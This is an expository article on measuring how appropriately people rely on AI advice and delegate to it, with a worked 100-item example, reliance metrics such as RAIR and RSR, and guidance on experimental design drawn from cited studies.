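# Measuring how well people rely on AI and choose what to delegate to it

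## What good reliance and good delegation mean

Reliance on AI is a person's use of an AI system's output to make a decision or finish a piece of work. A doctor may look at a program's reading of a scan before making a diagnosis. A loan officer may pass routine applications to a model and read only the unusual ones. The person and the AI could each do the work, but both make mistakes, partly on different cases. The result therefore depends on how good each of them is and on which cases the person relies on the AI for. Research on appropriate reliance tries to measure how well people choose those cases.

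People decide whether to rely on an AI in two kinds of situation. In the advice setting, the AI shows an answer and the person makes the final decision. In the delegation setting, the person either keeps an item (one case to decide, such as one scan or one application) or hands it to the AI, usually without seeing the AI's answer first. Experiments on appropriate reliance deal mostly with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 of them and found three competing views of appropriate reliance, all of which assume that the person receives advice and keeps the final say. Delegation belongs to the same subject, though, because the common definition of over-reliance covers both adopting a system's output when it is wrong and delegating to a system when one should not. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins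 and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on it "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave examples of each. In one case of misuse, pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Writers on AI now mostly speak of over-reliance (using the AI where one should not) and under-reliance (not using it where one should), and most of the difficulty is in deciding when one should use it.

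Lee and See also made the distinction between trust and reliance that most later work keeps. Trust is an attitude, in which a person expects the machine to help them reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines the terms in much the same way, with trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as whether people act on the advice.

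Trust and reliance do not always go together. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation, or trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

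Lee and See also distinguished the calibration of trust from its resolution. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in the machine's capability. A person's trust can be well calibrated but have little resolution if they trust the system about as much as it deserves overall, but nearly as much on the items it handles badly as on those it handles well.

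### A worked example: 100 items

Suppose a person and an AI face 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. A researcher knows how each would answer alone, whether the person felt sure of their own answer, and which questions went to the AI. The numbers are invented.

| Who would get the item right | Items | Person sure | Person unsure | Went to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
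| Both | 55 | 45 | 10 | 18 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 6 | 19 | 13 |
| Only the person | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 | 40 |

Working alone, the person gets 55 + 12 = 67 items right, and the AI gets 55 + 25 = 80. The team gets the 55 items in the first row right whoever handles them, and the 8 in the "neither" row wrong. Of the 25 items that only the AI gets right, 13 went to the AI. Of the 12 that only the person gets right, 4 went to the AI and 8 stayed with the person. The team score is therefore 55 + 13 + 8 = 76. An allocator who knew every result in advance would have reached 55 + 25 + 12 = 92.

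So this person gains nine items by using the AI, but would have gained thirteen by using it every time. This pattern is common. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, in which people with AI did better on average than people without it, but significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

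The same table works for both advice and delegation. With only two possible answers, the person and the AI give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. They differ only on the 25 + 12 = 37 decisive items, which exactly one of them would get right. In the advice setting, "went to the AI" means that the person's final answer on a decisive item was the AI's, which happened 17 times. On the other 63 items, the AI's answer matches the person's, so there is nothing to follow or refuse (assuming the person then sticks to the shared answer). In the delegation setting, all 40 hand-overs take place, but 23 of them don't affect whether the answer is right. The score is 76 in both settings.

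Schemmer and colleagues leave the agreements out of their measure because, when all the answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also leaves them out, defining the level of reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. Here that probability is 17 out of 37, or 46%, while the delegation rate is 40%.

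The fit is looser when there are three or more possible answers. The person and the AI can then disagree and both be wrong. They may also settle on an answer that neither first proposed, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts as part of complementarity but not as reliance proper.

### Complementary performance

A team shows complementary performance when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In the example, the team would need to get more than 80 items right, and it falls five short.

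A team can beat its stronger party only through the decisive items that the weaker party gets right and the stronger party gets wrong. Someone who always used the AI would already get the 55 items that both answer correctly and the 25 that only the AI does, so the only possible gain is the 12 that only the person answers correctly. If the table instead had both getting 67 right, only the AI 13, only the person none, and neither 20, the person would still score 67 and the AI 80, but no way of dividing the items could beat 80. You can't tell from the two parties' accuracy figures alone which of these situations a team is in.

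Several studies have run into this limit. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found smaller gains from AI assistance on the task where the AI's errors correlated most strongly with people's, and concluded that ideal partners make mistakes that overlap as little as possible. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), teams beat both the person and the AI, but by only about 3–4%, which the paper attributes to there being few items that only one of them could handle correctly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derived the conditions that the correlation between human and model errors must meet before a team can gain. Across a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet those conditions, and prompting them to make different errors from people's helped little. When a team fails to beat its better member, it may therefore have chosen badly which member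 to rely on for each item, or there may have been very few items where that choice mattered.

Conversely, people can rely on an AI very well and still get a poor result. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Without the AI, one person is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and sort the remaining images themselves. They finish at 82% and 55%. They use the AI equally well, and the 27-point gap comes from the difference in their own accuracy.

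### Judging a choice by its outcome or by what the person could expect

Under the outcome standard, using the AI is appropriate if it turns out to be right, and refusing it is appropriate if it turns out to be wrong. All three views in Raees and Papangelis's review judge choices against the correct answer in this way. Ten of the studies they reviewed apply the standard to every item, ten apply it only where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and two measure whether the AI's influence on the final decision was helpful or harmful.

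Under the expectation standard, using the AI is appropriate if the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know at the time. Fok and Weld call this strategy-graded reliance and prefer it. They suggest that seeing the best doctor in the world isn't inappropriate just because the treatment then fails. They also describe two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome standard, following the AI is right for one application and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

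The worked example has the same problem. On the 38 items where the person felt unsure, they would be right on 10 + 4 = 14 and the AI on 10 + 19 = 29. If the feeling of being unsure is all the person has to go on, they should delegate all 38. They will then get four items wrong that they would have got right alone, and these count as over-reliance under the outcome standard. But the person had no way to tell those four from the 19 that only the AI would get right, because they felt equally unsure about all of them. On the 62 sure items, the person is right on 53 and the AI on 51, so the person should keep them, even though this loses six items that only the AI would have got right. Someone who always followed this rule would score 53 + 29 = 82. This is better than the AI alone but ten short of the 92 possible with perfect foresight, and none of those ten misses is an error of judgement.

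The wrong choice also loses more right answers in the unsure group. Handing over all the sure items would lose two right answers on balance, whereas keeping all the unsure ones would lose fifteen. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition partly because it is binary, so it treats a near-tie the same as a case where one party is plainly better.

They raise a more serious objection, that the outcome standard can make the same team look both over-reliant and under-reliant. If we count every item in the advice setting, the person in the table ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 12 of the 20 items it gets wrong, or 60% (the 8 that both get wrong and the 4 where the person gave up a correct answer). The person rejects the AI's answer on 12 of the 80 items it gets right, or 15%. These rates make over-reliance look like the main problem. But the person would have scored higher by always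 following the AI, as we would expect of someone who under-relies. Guo and colleagues point to published experiments with the same contradiction. It affects how to interpret findings like that of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where people corrected wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The person in the table also corrects 40% of the AI's errors but would still gain from using it more.

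The expectation standard is hard to apply because it requires deciding what the person could have known. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones. If all the AI's errors are random, the best policy is always to use whichever party is better on average, and complementary performance is impossible. If the errors are systematic, a person who knows the pattern can override the AI where it fails, like Fok and Weld's photographer, who knows that automatic exposure fails on snow and overrides it there. In the advice setting, a person can also use the recommendation itself to decide whether to rely on it. For example, someone who knows that an AI hardly ever raises a false alarm can accept its positive findings and check the negative ones. Someone who delegates without seeing the answer cannot do this, so relying on the AI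 might be sound for them but careless for someone who has seen its answer.

I think most of the appeal of the outcome standard is practical.

Using it requires only the two answers and the correct answer. The expectation standard requires an estimate of how often each party is right on items that look alike to the person, which takes many items of each kind.

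## Collecting data that can show whether reliance was appropriate

Ordinary work seldom produces all three of the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer. When a loan officer passes an application to a model, nobody learns what the officer would have decided, and a doctor who reads a scan with the AI's finding already on the screen never makes an unaided reading. Researchers have to design studies that collect the missing answers, and the way they collect them can change how people behave.

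### Getting both answers on the same items

The most direct method is to have the person answer first, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this design, called the judge-advisor system, as widely adopted in this research. For each item, the researcher knows whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and what the person did when the two disagreed.

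Two common scores depend on this information. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. In the worked example, RAIR is 13 out of 25, or 52%, and RSR is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

Another method is to have a separate group answer without AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned participants to five conditions, one of which had no AI. This method doesn't interfere with how people use the advice they get, but researchers can't tell what any one of them would have answered alone.

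A study can still estimate the averages by comparing two groups. Suppose one group works through the 100 items alone and another works with the AI, and both behave on average like the person in the example. On the 80 items that the AI gets right, the first group gets 55 right and the second gets 68. The second group therefore avoids 13 of the 25 mistakes it would have made alone, and that fraction is the RAIR. On the 20 items that the AI gets wrong, the first group gets 12 right and the second gets 8, so the RSR is 8 out of 12. The calculation works only if each item has two possible answers and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares.

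When people choose what to delegate, researchers can easily find out how the AI would have done on the items people keep, by running it on those items without showing them the results. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, used a similar approach to study advice. Their 80 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man and could press a key to see an AI's prediction, which they did for 27% of the pairs. The researchers had a prediction for every pair, so they could also examine the cases where participants didn't ask for it. Participants did better with the prediction than without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong.

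It is harder to find out how the person would have answered alone. Someone who answers an item before deciding whether to delegate it has already done the work that delegation would save. It is usually better to ask for the person's answer later, without showing the AI's output, or to have a separate group answer the items. In live work, people can't redo everything, but random audits can supply some of the missing answers.

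Whichever method they choose, researchers should keep one record for each person and item, with both answers, the correct answer, the order of the trials and the time taken. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes computing reliance measures from such logs. Researchers should also record each person's confidence in their first answer. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), each additional point of confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the chance that a person would change their answer by 0.49 percentage points.

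### Answer first or advice first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

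The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the answer-first group. Most findings were absent, and both the AI and the radiologists usually marked them that way, which hides much of the difference between the groups. When the AI flagged a finding, the advice-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and the answer-first radiologists 65%. The answer-first group revised only 70 of its 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's.

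Answering first reduced reliance, but it is unclear whether this made reliance more appropriate. Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. When the AI was right on these findings, the advice-first group was 96% accurate and the answer-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% and 66%, a gap well within sampling error. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90%, and the AI alone reached 94%. With only 19 participants, the study could not have detected a small difference in accuracy.

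Other experiments support the same conclusion. In a later experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people matched faces about equally well whether they saw the AI's prediction immediately or only after giving an answer that contradicted it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who had already read product reviews often didn't change their opinion at all after seeing an AI summary of them.

Asking people for a first answer changes the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu cite earlier research in which people's final judgments differed depending on whether they had first stated one of their own, and conclude that the question itself acts like a treatment. A person who has answered has usually thought about the item and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

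Researchers need to record people's own opinions before showing them the AI's advice, because the advice influences the opinions they give afterwards. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three criminal cases with the help of a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last one. On that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. On the two cases where the AI was correct, the second group did better, with 63.2% judging both correctly compared with 35.1% of the first group.

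The 66.2% who were accurate had not yet seen any advice, so these figures do not show that answering first protects people from bad advice. Once the answer-first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it, only 43.2% were accurate, compared with 34.2% of the advice-first group at the same step. That difference was not statistically significant.

Whether a study should ask for people's answers before or after showing them the AI's advice depends on how people will use the tool. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) asked for answers first to imitate a student who tries a problem before turning to a chatbot. It warns that showing the advice with the question gives people less reason to engage, which can make over-reliance artificially high. But some real systems show their advice first. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a program used in Catalonia to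 predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the program's assessment, then confirm or modify it. An answer-first study would probably underestimate how much those officials rely on the program, so a study of such a system should show the advice first and have a separate group answer alone.

When a study compares two versions of a tool, the version can affect participants' first answers as well as their final ones. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) let participants revise an answer only when the AI disagreed with them, and acknowledges that its treatment might have made people try harder on their first answers. In that case, the treatment and control groups would have received advice on different sets of images. Researchers should check that first answers are equally accurate in both conditions before comparing how people responded to the advice.

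### Changes of mind that the advice did not cause

People sometimes change an answer just because someone asks them again. They notice a mistake, guess differently the second time, or take the repeated question as a hint that they were wrong. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who first disagrees with the AI and then switches ends up with the AI's answer. The study counts this as reliance even if the person ignored the advice.

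The remedy is a control group that answers every item twice and sees no advice in between. The researcher still runs the AI on these items, without showing participants its answers, to find out which changes would have counted as switches. Suppose that the control group in the worked example corrects its answers on 3 of the 25 items that only the AI gets right, and abandons its correct answer on 1 of the 12 items that only the person gets right. RAIR would then be 12% without advice, so the advice accounts for 40 of the 52 points. RSR would be 92% without advice, so the advice lowered it by 25 points. Without the control group, a researcher would attribute all four abandoned correct answers to the advice, although the person would have abandoned one of them anyway.

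A group that works alone and answers once cannot provide this correction, because it shows how accurate people are without the AI but not how often they change their minds. Researchers can also mix trials without advice into the main experiment. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a silent silhouette replaced the adviser on 4 of every 44 trials. This was meant to encourage participants to take both of their judgments seriously, but such trials could also show how often each person changes an answer without advice.

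The size of the problem probably varies a lot between tasks. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists made only 5 of their 70 revisions when the AI already agreed with them, which suggests that they rarely changed their minds spontaneously. But the AI's agreement is itself a reason to leave an answer alone, and many of the findings were plainly absent. People guessing between two options are likely to be less consistent.

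### The mix of items and the AI's error rate

A good AI makes few mistakes, so a realistic set of items gives researchers few chances to see how people handle them. Kokje and colleagues kept their AI's accuracy at its true level of 92.5%, which left three wrong predictions in each block of 40 pairs. They suggest that this small number may be why some of their comparisons on the wrongly predicted pairs were not significant. Many researchers include extra mistakes instead, and some make half of the advice wrong.

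Raising the share of wrong AI answers makes RSR easier to measure but distorts the team's score. The person in the worked example gets 85% of items right when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the researcher made half of the AI's answers wrong and the person's behavior didn't change, the team would score 62.5%. Working alone on the same mix, the person would score about 64%. The AI would seem to do slight harm, although it raised the person's score from 67% to 76% on the original items. Researchers should therefore reweight team accuracy to the AI's real error rate. RAIR and RSR don't need this adjustment, because RAIR uses only items the AI gets right and RSR uses only items it gets wrong.

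Reweighting assumes that people treat unreliable and reliable AIs the same way. Whether they do depends partly on whether they can tell them apart. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback on their answers came to rely less on unhelpful assistants than on helpful ones. Without feedback, repeated exposure to the assistants made no difference. But Kokje and colleagues cite face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2023) in which people adjusted to the AI's accuracy without being told what it was, perhaps because some mistakes were visible in the photographs. Withholding feedback therefore limits the distortion but doesn't remove it.

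*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) found that two AIs with the same error rate can also produce very different reliance. It examined how class imbalance, where some outcomes are much rarer than others in an AI's training data, interacts with base-rate neglect, the human tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. Each participant saw 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right on exactly half.

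With the balanced AI, mean RAIR was 0.55 and mean RSR was 0.58. With the unbalanced AI, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75, so people were much better at rejecting wrong advice but much worse at accepting correct advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the AI's bias towards dengue and stopped relying on it altogether.

I think the choice of items may explain part of this result. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, yet the unbalanced AI's cases contained many dengue patients. Someone who believed the instructions would have rejected most dengue diagnoses, including correct ones, and so would have received a low RAIR. Sensible judgments can look like under-reliance if the items don't match what people know about how common each outcome is.

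The participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, also changed over time. They chose dengue more often as they worked with the unbalanced AI and less often as they worked with the balanced one. This analysis is exploratory because the researchers added it after registering their plan. If the result holds up, first answers in a long session no longer measure what people would do without the AI, and measuring that requires a group that never works with it.

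### Correct answers, real AI and incentives

Errors in the answer key affect the smaller group of decisive items most. Suppose that 8% of the correct answers in the worked example are recorded wrongly. About 2 of the 25 items that only the AI gets right will then be counted as items that only the person gets right, and about 1 of the 12 will move the other way. RSR is then computed from 13 items, 2 of which don't belong, and a person who rightly followed the AI on those 2 will seem to have over-relied.

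For some tasks the truth is known from the start, as with photographs of the same man, but for others researchers rely on expert opinion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three adjudicators independently assessed the physicians' diagnoses. Their agreement was 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fogliato and colleagues took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, whose kappa was only 0.44, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. Given this low agreement, they repeated their analysis on the findings where they expected the least disagreement.

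Researchers must also decide whether to use a real or a simulated AI. With a simulated AI, they can choose which items it gets wrong, as Agudo and colleagues did by having theirs contradict the witness testimony. But real systems may fail on the same difficult items as people. If the simulated errors fall on easy items instead, the study will have more cases that only the person gets right, and participants will catch the AI's mistakes more easily.

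A useful compromise is to collect a real model's answers in advance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had GPT-5.1 assess the used cars in that experiment before any participant saw them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) first let participants query a model live, then repeated the study with stored answers from the same model to avoid failed queries and delays. Storing answers also ensures that everyone sees the same advice on the same item. Stored answers are less suitable for studying conversations, where people can question the AI's answer.

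Payment matters mainly because people have little reason to work on their first answer if only the final one earns money. They will make more initial mistakes, and correcting those mistakes after seeing the advice will look like good use of the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* offered a bonus for each answer, which gave people a reason to work on both.

### How many items and how many people

A study with 100 items sounds reasonably large, but RAIR in the worked example depends on only 25 of them and RSR on 12. For a share p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 13 out of 25 this gives 52% plus or minus 20 percentage points, and with 8 out of 12 it gives 67% plus or minus 27. The person's true RSR could be anywhere from about 40% to over 90%. (The formula is rough for samples this small. A Wilson interval, which suits them better, runs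 from 39% to 86%.)

For a 10-point margin of error on RSR, the researcher needs about 85 items that only the person gets right, which means about 710 items in total. A 5-point margin requires about 2,850 in total. A pilot study can show how often only the person is right before the researcher chooses a sample size.

These calculations treat every answer as separate evidence about one person. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general, and several answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who trusts the AI on one item will probably trust it on others. If each person contributes m answers and any two of them have a correlation of r, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 12 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the 85 items become about 180. The study then needs at least 15 people working through 100 items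 each.

In the radiology experiment, the AI flagged about 145 findings, so the 11 advice-first radiologists made about 1,600 judgments on flagged findings. If these judgments were independent, the standard error on the 71% figure would be about 1 percentage point. Fogliato and colleagues resampled whole participants instead of single judgments and got a standard error of 3 points, roughly what 230 independent judgments would give.

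Answers to the same item are not independent either, because a misleading photograph misleads many people. Researchers commonly handle both problems with a mixed-effects logistic regression. To compare RAIR between two versions of a tool, for example, they would take the items where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and fit:

log-odds of switching = a + b × version + person effect + item effect

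The person effect accounts for some people switching more readily than others, and the item effect accounts for some items prompting more switching. The model estimates how much each effect varies, and b is the difference between the two versions after adjusting for both. A second model, fitted to the other decisive items, estimates the same quantities for RSR.

Kokje and colleagues used a model of this form for accuracy and agreement with the AI. In their first experiment, accuracy varied more between face pairs (variance 1.82) than between participants (0.65). In a task like this, recruiting more people to judge the same few items adds little to what researchers can conclude about new items.

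Von Felten and colleagues took a simpler approach. They calculated one RAIR and one RSR for each participant under each AI, then compared the pairs of scores. This accounts for repeated answers from one person but not for differences between items, so their result could partly reflect the particular 60 cases they drew for each AI. Ruling that out would require a test with new cases.

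## Why agreement and delegation rates do not show calibrated trust

Agreement and delegation rates use every item, unlike RAIR and RSR, which each use only a small part of the data. They also don't require knowing the correct answers, as RAIR and RSR do, so a company can often calculate them from logs it already keeps. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies have used the number of times people agree with an AI to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. However, an agreement rate cannot establish either, even when it equals the AI's accuracy.

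### What the rates count

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. In the worked example, the person gives the same answer as the AI on 63 items from the start and switches to its answer on 17 more, so the rate is 80%. The switch rate, given earlier as 46%, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The delegation rate, given earlier as 40%, is the share of items the person hands over to the AI.

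Researchers need the AI's answers and the final decisions to calculate the agreement rate. The switch rate also requires the person's first answers, while the delegation rate requires only a record of who handled each item. Papers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check each rate's denominator. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses "switch rate" for changes of mind as a share of all the AI's recommendations, which would be 17% in the example.

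### When agreement equals the AI's accuracy

Someone who followed the AI whenever it was right and overrode it whenever it was wrong would agree with it exactly as often as it was right. An 80% agreement rate with an AI that is 80% accurate therefore looks like well-calibrated trust. But many other patterns of behaviour produce the same figure. With two possible answers, and everything expressed as a percentage of all items:

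agreement rate − AI accuracy = wrong AI answers accepted − correct AI answers rejected

The person in the example accepts 12 wrong answers and rejects 12 correct ones. These mistakes cancel out in the agreement rate, but each one leaves the team with a wrong answer.

The same 80% agreement rate could have produced a much better or much worse score. If all 17 switches had been on items that only the AI gets right, the person would have kept all 12 of their own correct answers and the team would have scored 55 + 17 + 12 = 84, beating the AI. If the person had given up all 12 of those answers and made only 5 useful switches, the team would have scored 55 + 5 = 60, which is worse than the person would do unaided.

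The same delegation rate can produce an even wider range of scores. A person who delegates 40 items could include all 25 that only the AI gets right, plus 15 where the choice doesn't matter, and score 92. They could instead delegate the 12 items that only they get right, plus 28 where the choice doesn't matter, and score 55.

### The general relation between following and accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range for any two-answer task in which a person sees a recommendation and either follows or overrides it. They assume that the AI does better than chance. If A is the percentage of recommendations that the person follows and P is the AI's accuracy, their result simplifies to:

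lowest possible accuracy = |A + P − 100|

highest possible accuracy = 100 − |A − P|

When A and P are both 80, accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The upper limit is higher than the 84% in the worked example because it assumes the person could override all 20 of the AI's mistakes. The person in the example makes 8 of the same mistakes, so they have no reason to override the AI in those cases.

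The formulas also show that a person can beat the AI only if they follow more than 2P − 100 percent of its recommendations, where P is the AI's accuracy in percent. This threshold is 60% for an AI that is 80% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. Someone who overrides the 90% accurate AI a quarter of the time will therefore do worse than the AI, however carefully they choose which recommendations to override.

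If a paper reports the final accuracy F as well as A and P, readers can calculate the percentage of decisions in which people followed correct advice as (F + A + P − 100)/2. In the example, this is (76 + 80 + 80 − 100)/2 = 68. By subtraction, people accepted 12 wrong answers, rejected 12 correct ones and overrode 8 wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues applied this calculation to a study by Liu and colleagues (2021). People given static explanations followed 85.9% of the recommendations of an AI that was 67.4% accurate, and were right 61.5% of the time. They therefore overrode correct advice in 10.0% of decisions and wrong advice in only 4.1%. Someone who followed 85.9% of the recommendations at random would be right about 62.5% of the time, so these people showed no sign of knowing when the AI was wrong.

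To compare studies, Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a quality score that is 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given rate of following the AI's advice and 1 for the best. The score was 0.29 for the static explanations in Liu and colleagues' study and 0.53 in an earlier study by Schoeffer and colleagues in which people had no explanations. The score depends partly on the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as independent. A person who cannot tell right from wrong advice would get about 0.33 with the AI in Liu and colleagues' study and 0.43 with the AI in the earlier one. The AIs' different accuracies could therefore account for about 0.1 of the 0.24 difference between the two studies' scores.

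### What changing people's reliance can achieve

An intervention such as an explanation or a warning can change how often people follow the AI, how well they choose when to follow it, or both. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical AI that is 70% accurate. At first, people follow half of its recommendations at random and are right 50% of the time. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and their accuracy rises to 60%. Another makes them follow 90%, and their accuracy also rises to 60%, although every recommendation they reject is correct. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the two explanations worked equally well.

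Making people follow the AI more often can raise their accuracy even if they don't learn when it is right. For an AI that is 80% accurate, each additional 10 percentage points of random following adds 6 points of expected accuracy. But expected accuracy peaks at 80%, when they follow every recommendation. To do reliably better than the AI, they need to recognize at least some of its mistakes.

Making people follow the AI less often can also lower their accuracy, even if it brings the agreement rate closer to the AI's accuracy. Something like this happened in Schoeffer and colleagues' earlier study, where the AI was 57.1% accurate. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered the share of AI recommendations people followed from 59.6% to 56.5%, close to the AI's accuracy, but the share of correct decisions also fell, from 59.5% to 58.0%. A drop that small may be noise. Schoeffer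 and colleagues found the same pattern in an image-classification study by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), where asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice brought the rate at which they followed it closer to the AI's accuracy but made their decisions less accurate. Neither result supports using the agreement rate as a target.

Schoeffer and colleagues call people over-reliant when they follow the AI more often than it is right. By this definition, the people in Liu and colleagues' study over-relied, even though following every recommendation would have raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 67.4%. If they had followed only 67.4% of the recommendations, the supposedly ideal rate, without getting better at spotting mistakes, their accuracy would have fallen to about 56%.

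The person in the worked example would also count as over-reliant if they used the AI only when unsure, even though this rule raises their score to 82. They would agree with the AI on 63 + 23 = 86 items, more than the 80 it gets right. When the AI is much better than the person, a very high agreement rate may show that the person has recognized this.

A person who almost always agrees with an AI may have stopped checking its advice, even if the results are good. Suppose an AI is 60% accurate, and a person follows it on 95 of 100 decisions and overrides it on 5 chosen at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person has a 31% chance of being more accurate than the AI. If one team narrowly outperforms its AI, that is therefore weak evidence that the person contributed anything.

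### Agreement without influence

People can agree with an AI because they changed their minds or because they had already reached the same answer. Campagner and colleagues examined this difference in four studies of medical diagnosis, all using the answer-first design. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the participant counts for the separate studies add up to 314.

Campagner and colleagues calculated an influence index to measure how much the advice influenced people's diagnoses. They took the agreement between the final diagnoses and the AI's, adjusted for chance agreement, and subtracted the same figure for the first diagnoses. An index of 0 means that agreement was no higher after the advice than before it.

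*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) analyzes the same four projects and reports switch rates as a share of disagreements. The table combines figures from both papers.

| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 71% | 13% | 0.00 |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 78% | 72% | 44% | 0.27 |
| ECG | 21 | 70% | 79% | 32% | 0.18 |
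| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 81% | 26–30% | 0.13 |

The final agreement rates in the MRI and X-ray studies are almost identical, but the AI's advice changed far more diagnoses in the X-ray study. Participants in that study switched to the AI's answer in 19% of all diagnoses and away from it in about 5%, so agreement must have risen from about 58% to 72%. In the MRI study, radiologists switched in each direction in about 3% of diagnoses, and agreement stayed at about 71%. They were already 79% accurate without help, and they mostly agreed with the AI because both were usually right.

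These comparisons need some caution. The X-ray figures come from seven people looking at 12 images each, or 84 decisions. The MRI study's index is zero overall but between 0.03 and 0.18 for its subgroups, so the AI probably had a slight influence.

In the endoscopy study, as in the worked example, the agreement rate (81%) was almost the same as the AI's accuracy (80%). Yet when a clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer nearly twice as often as they switched. The agreement rate does not show this considerable under-reliance.

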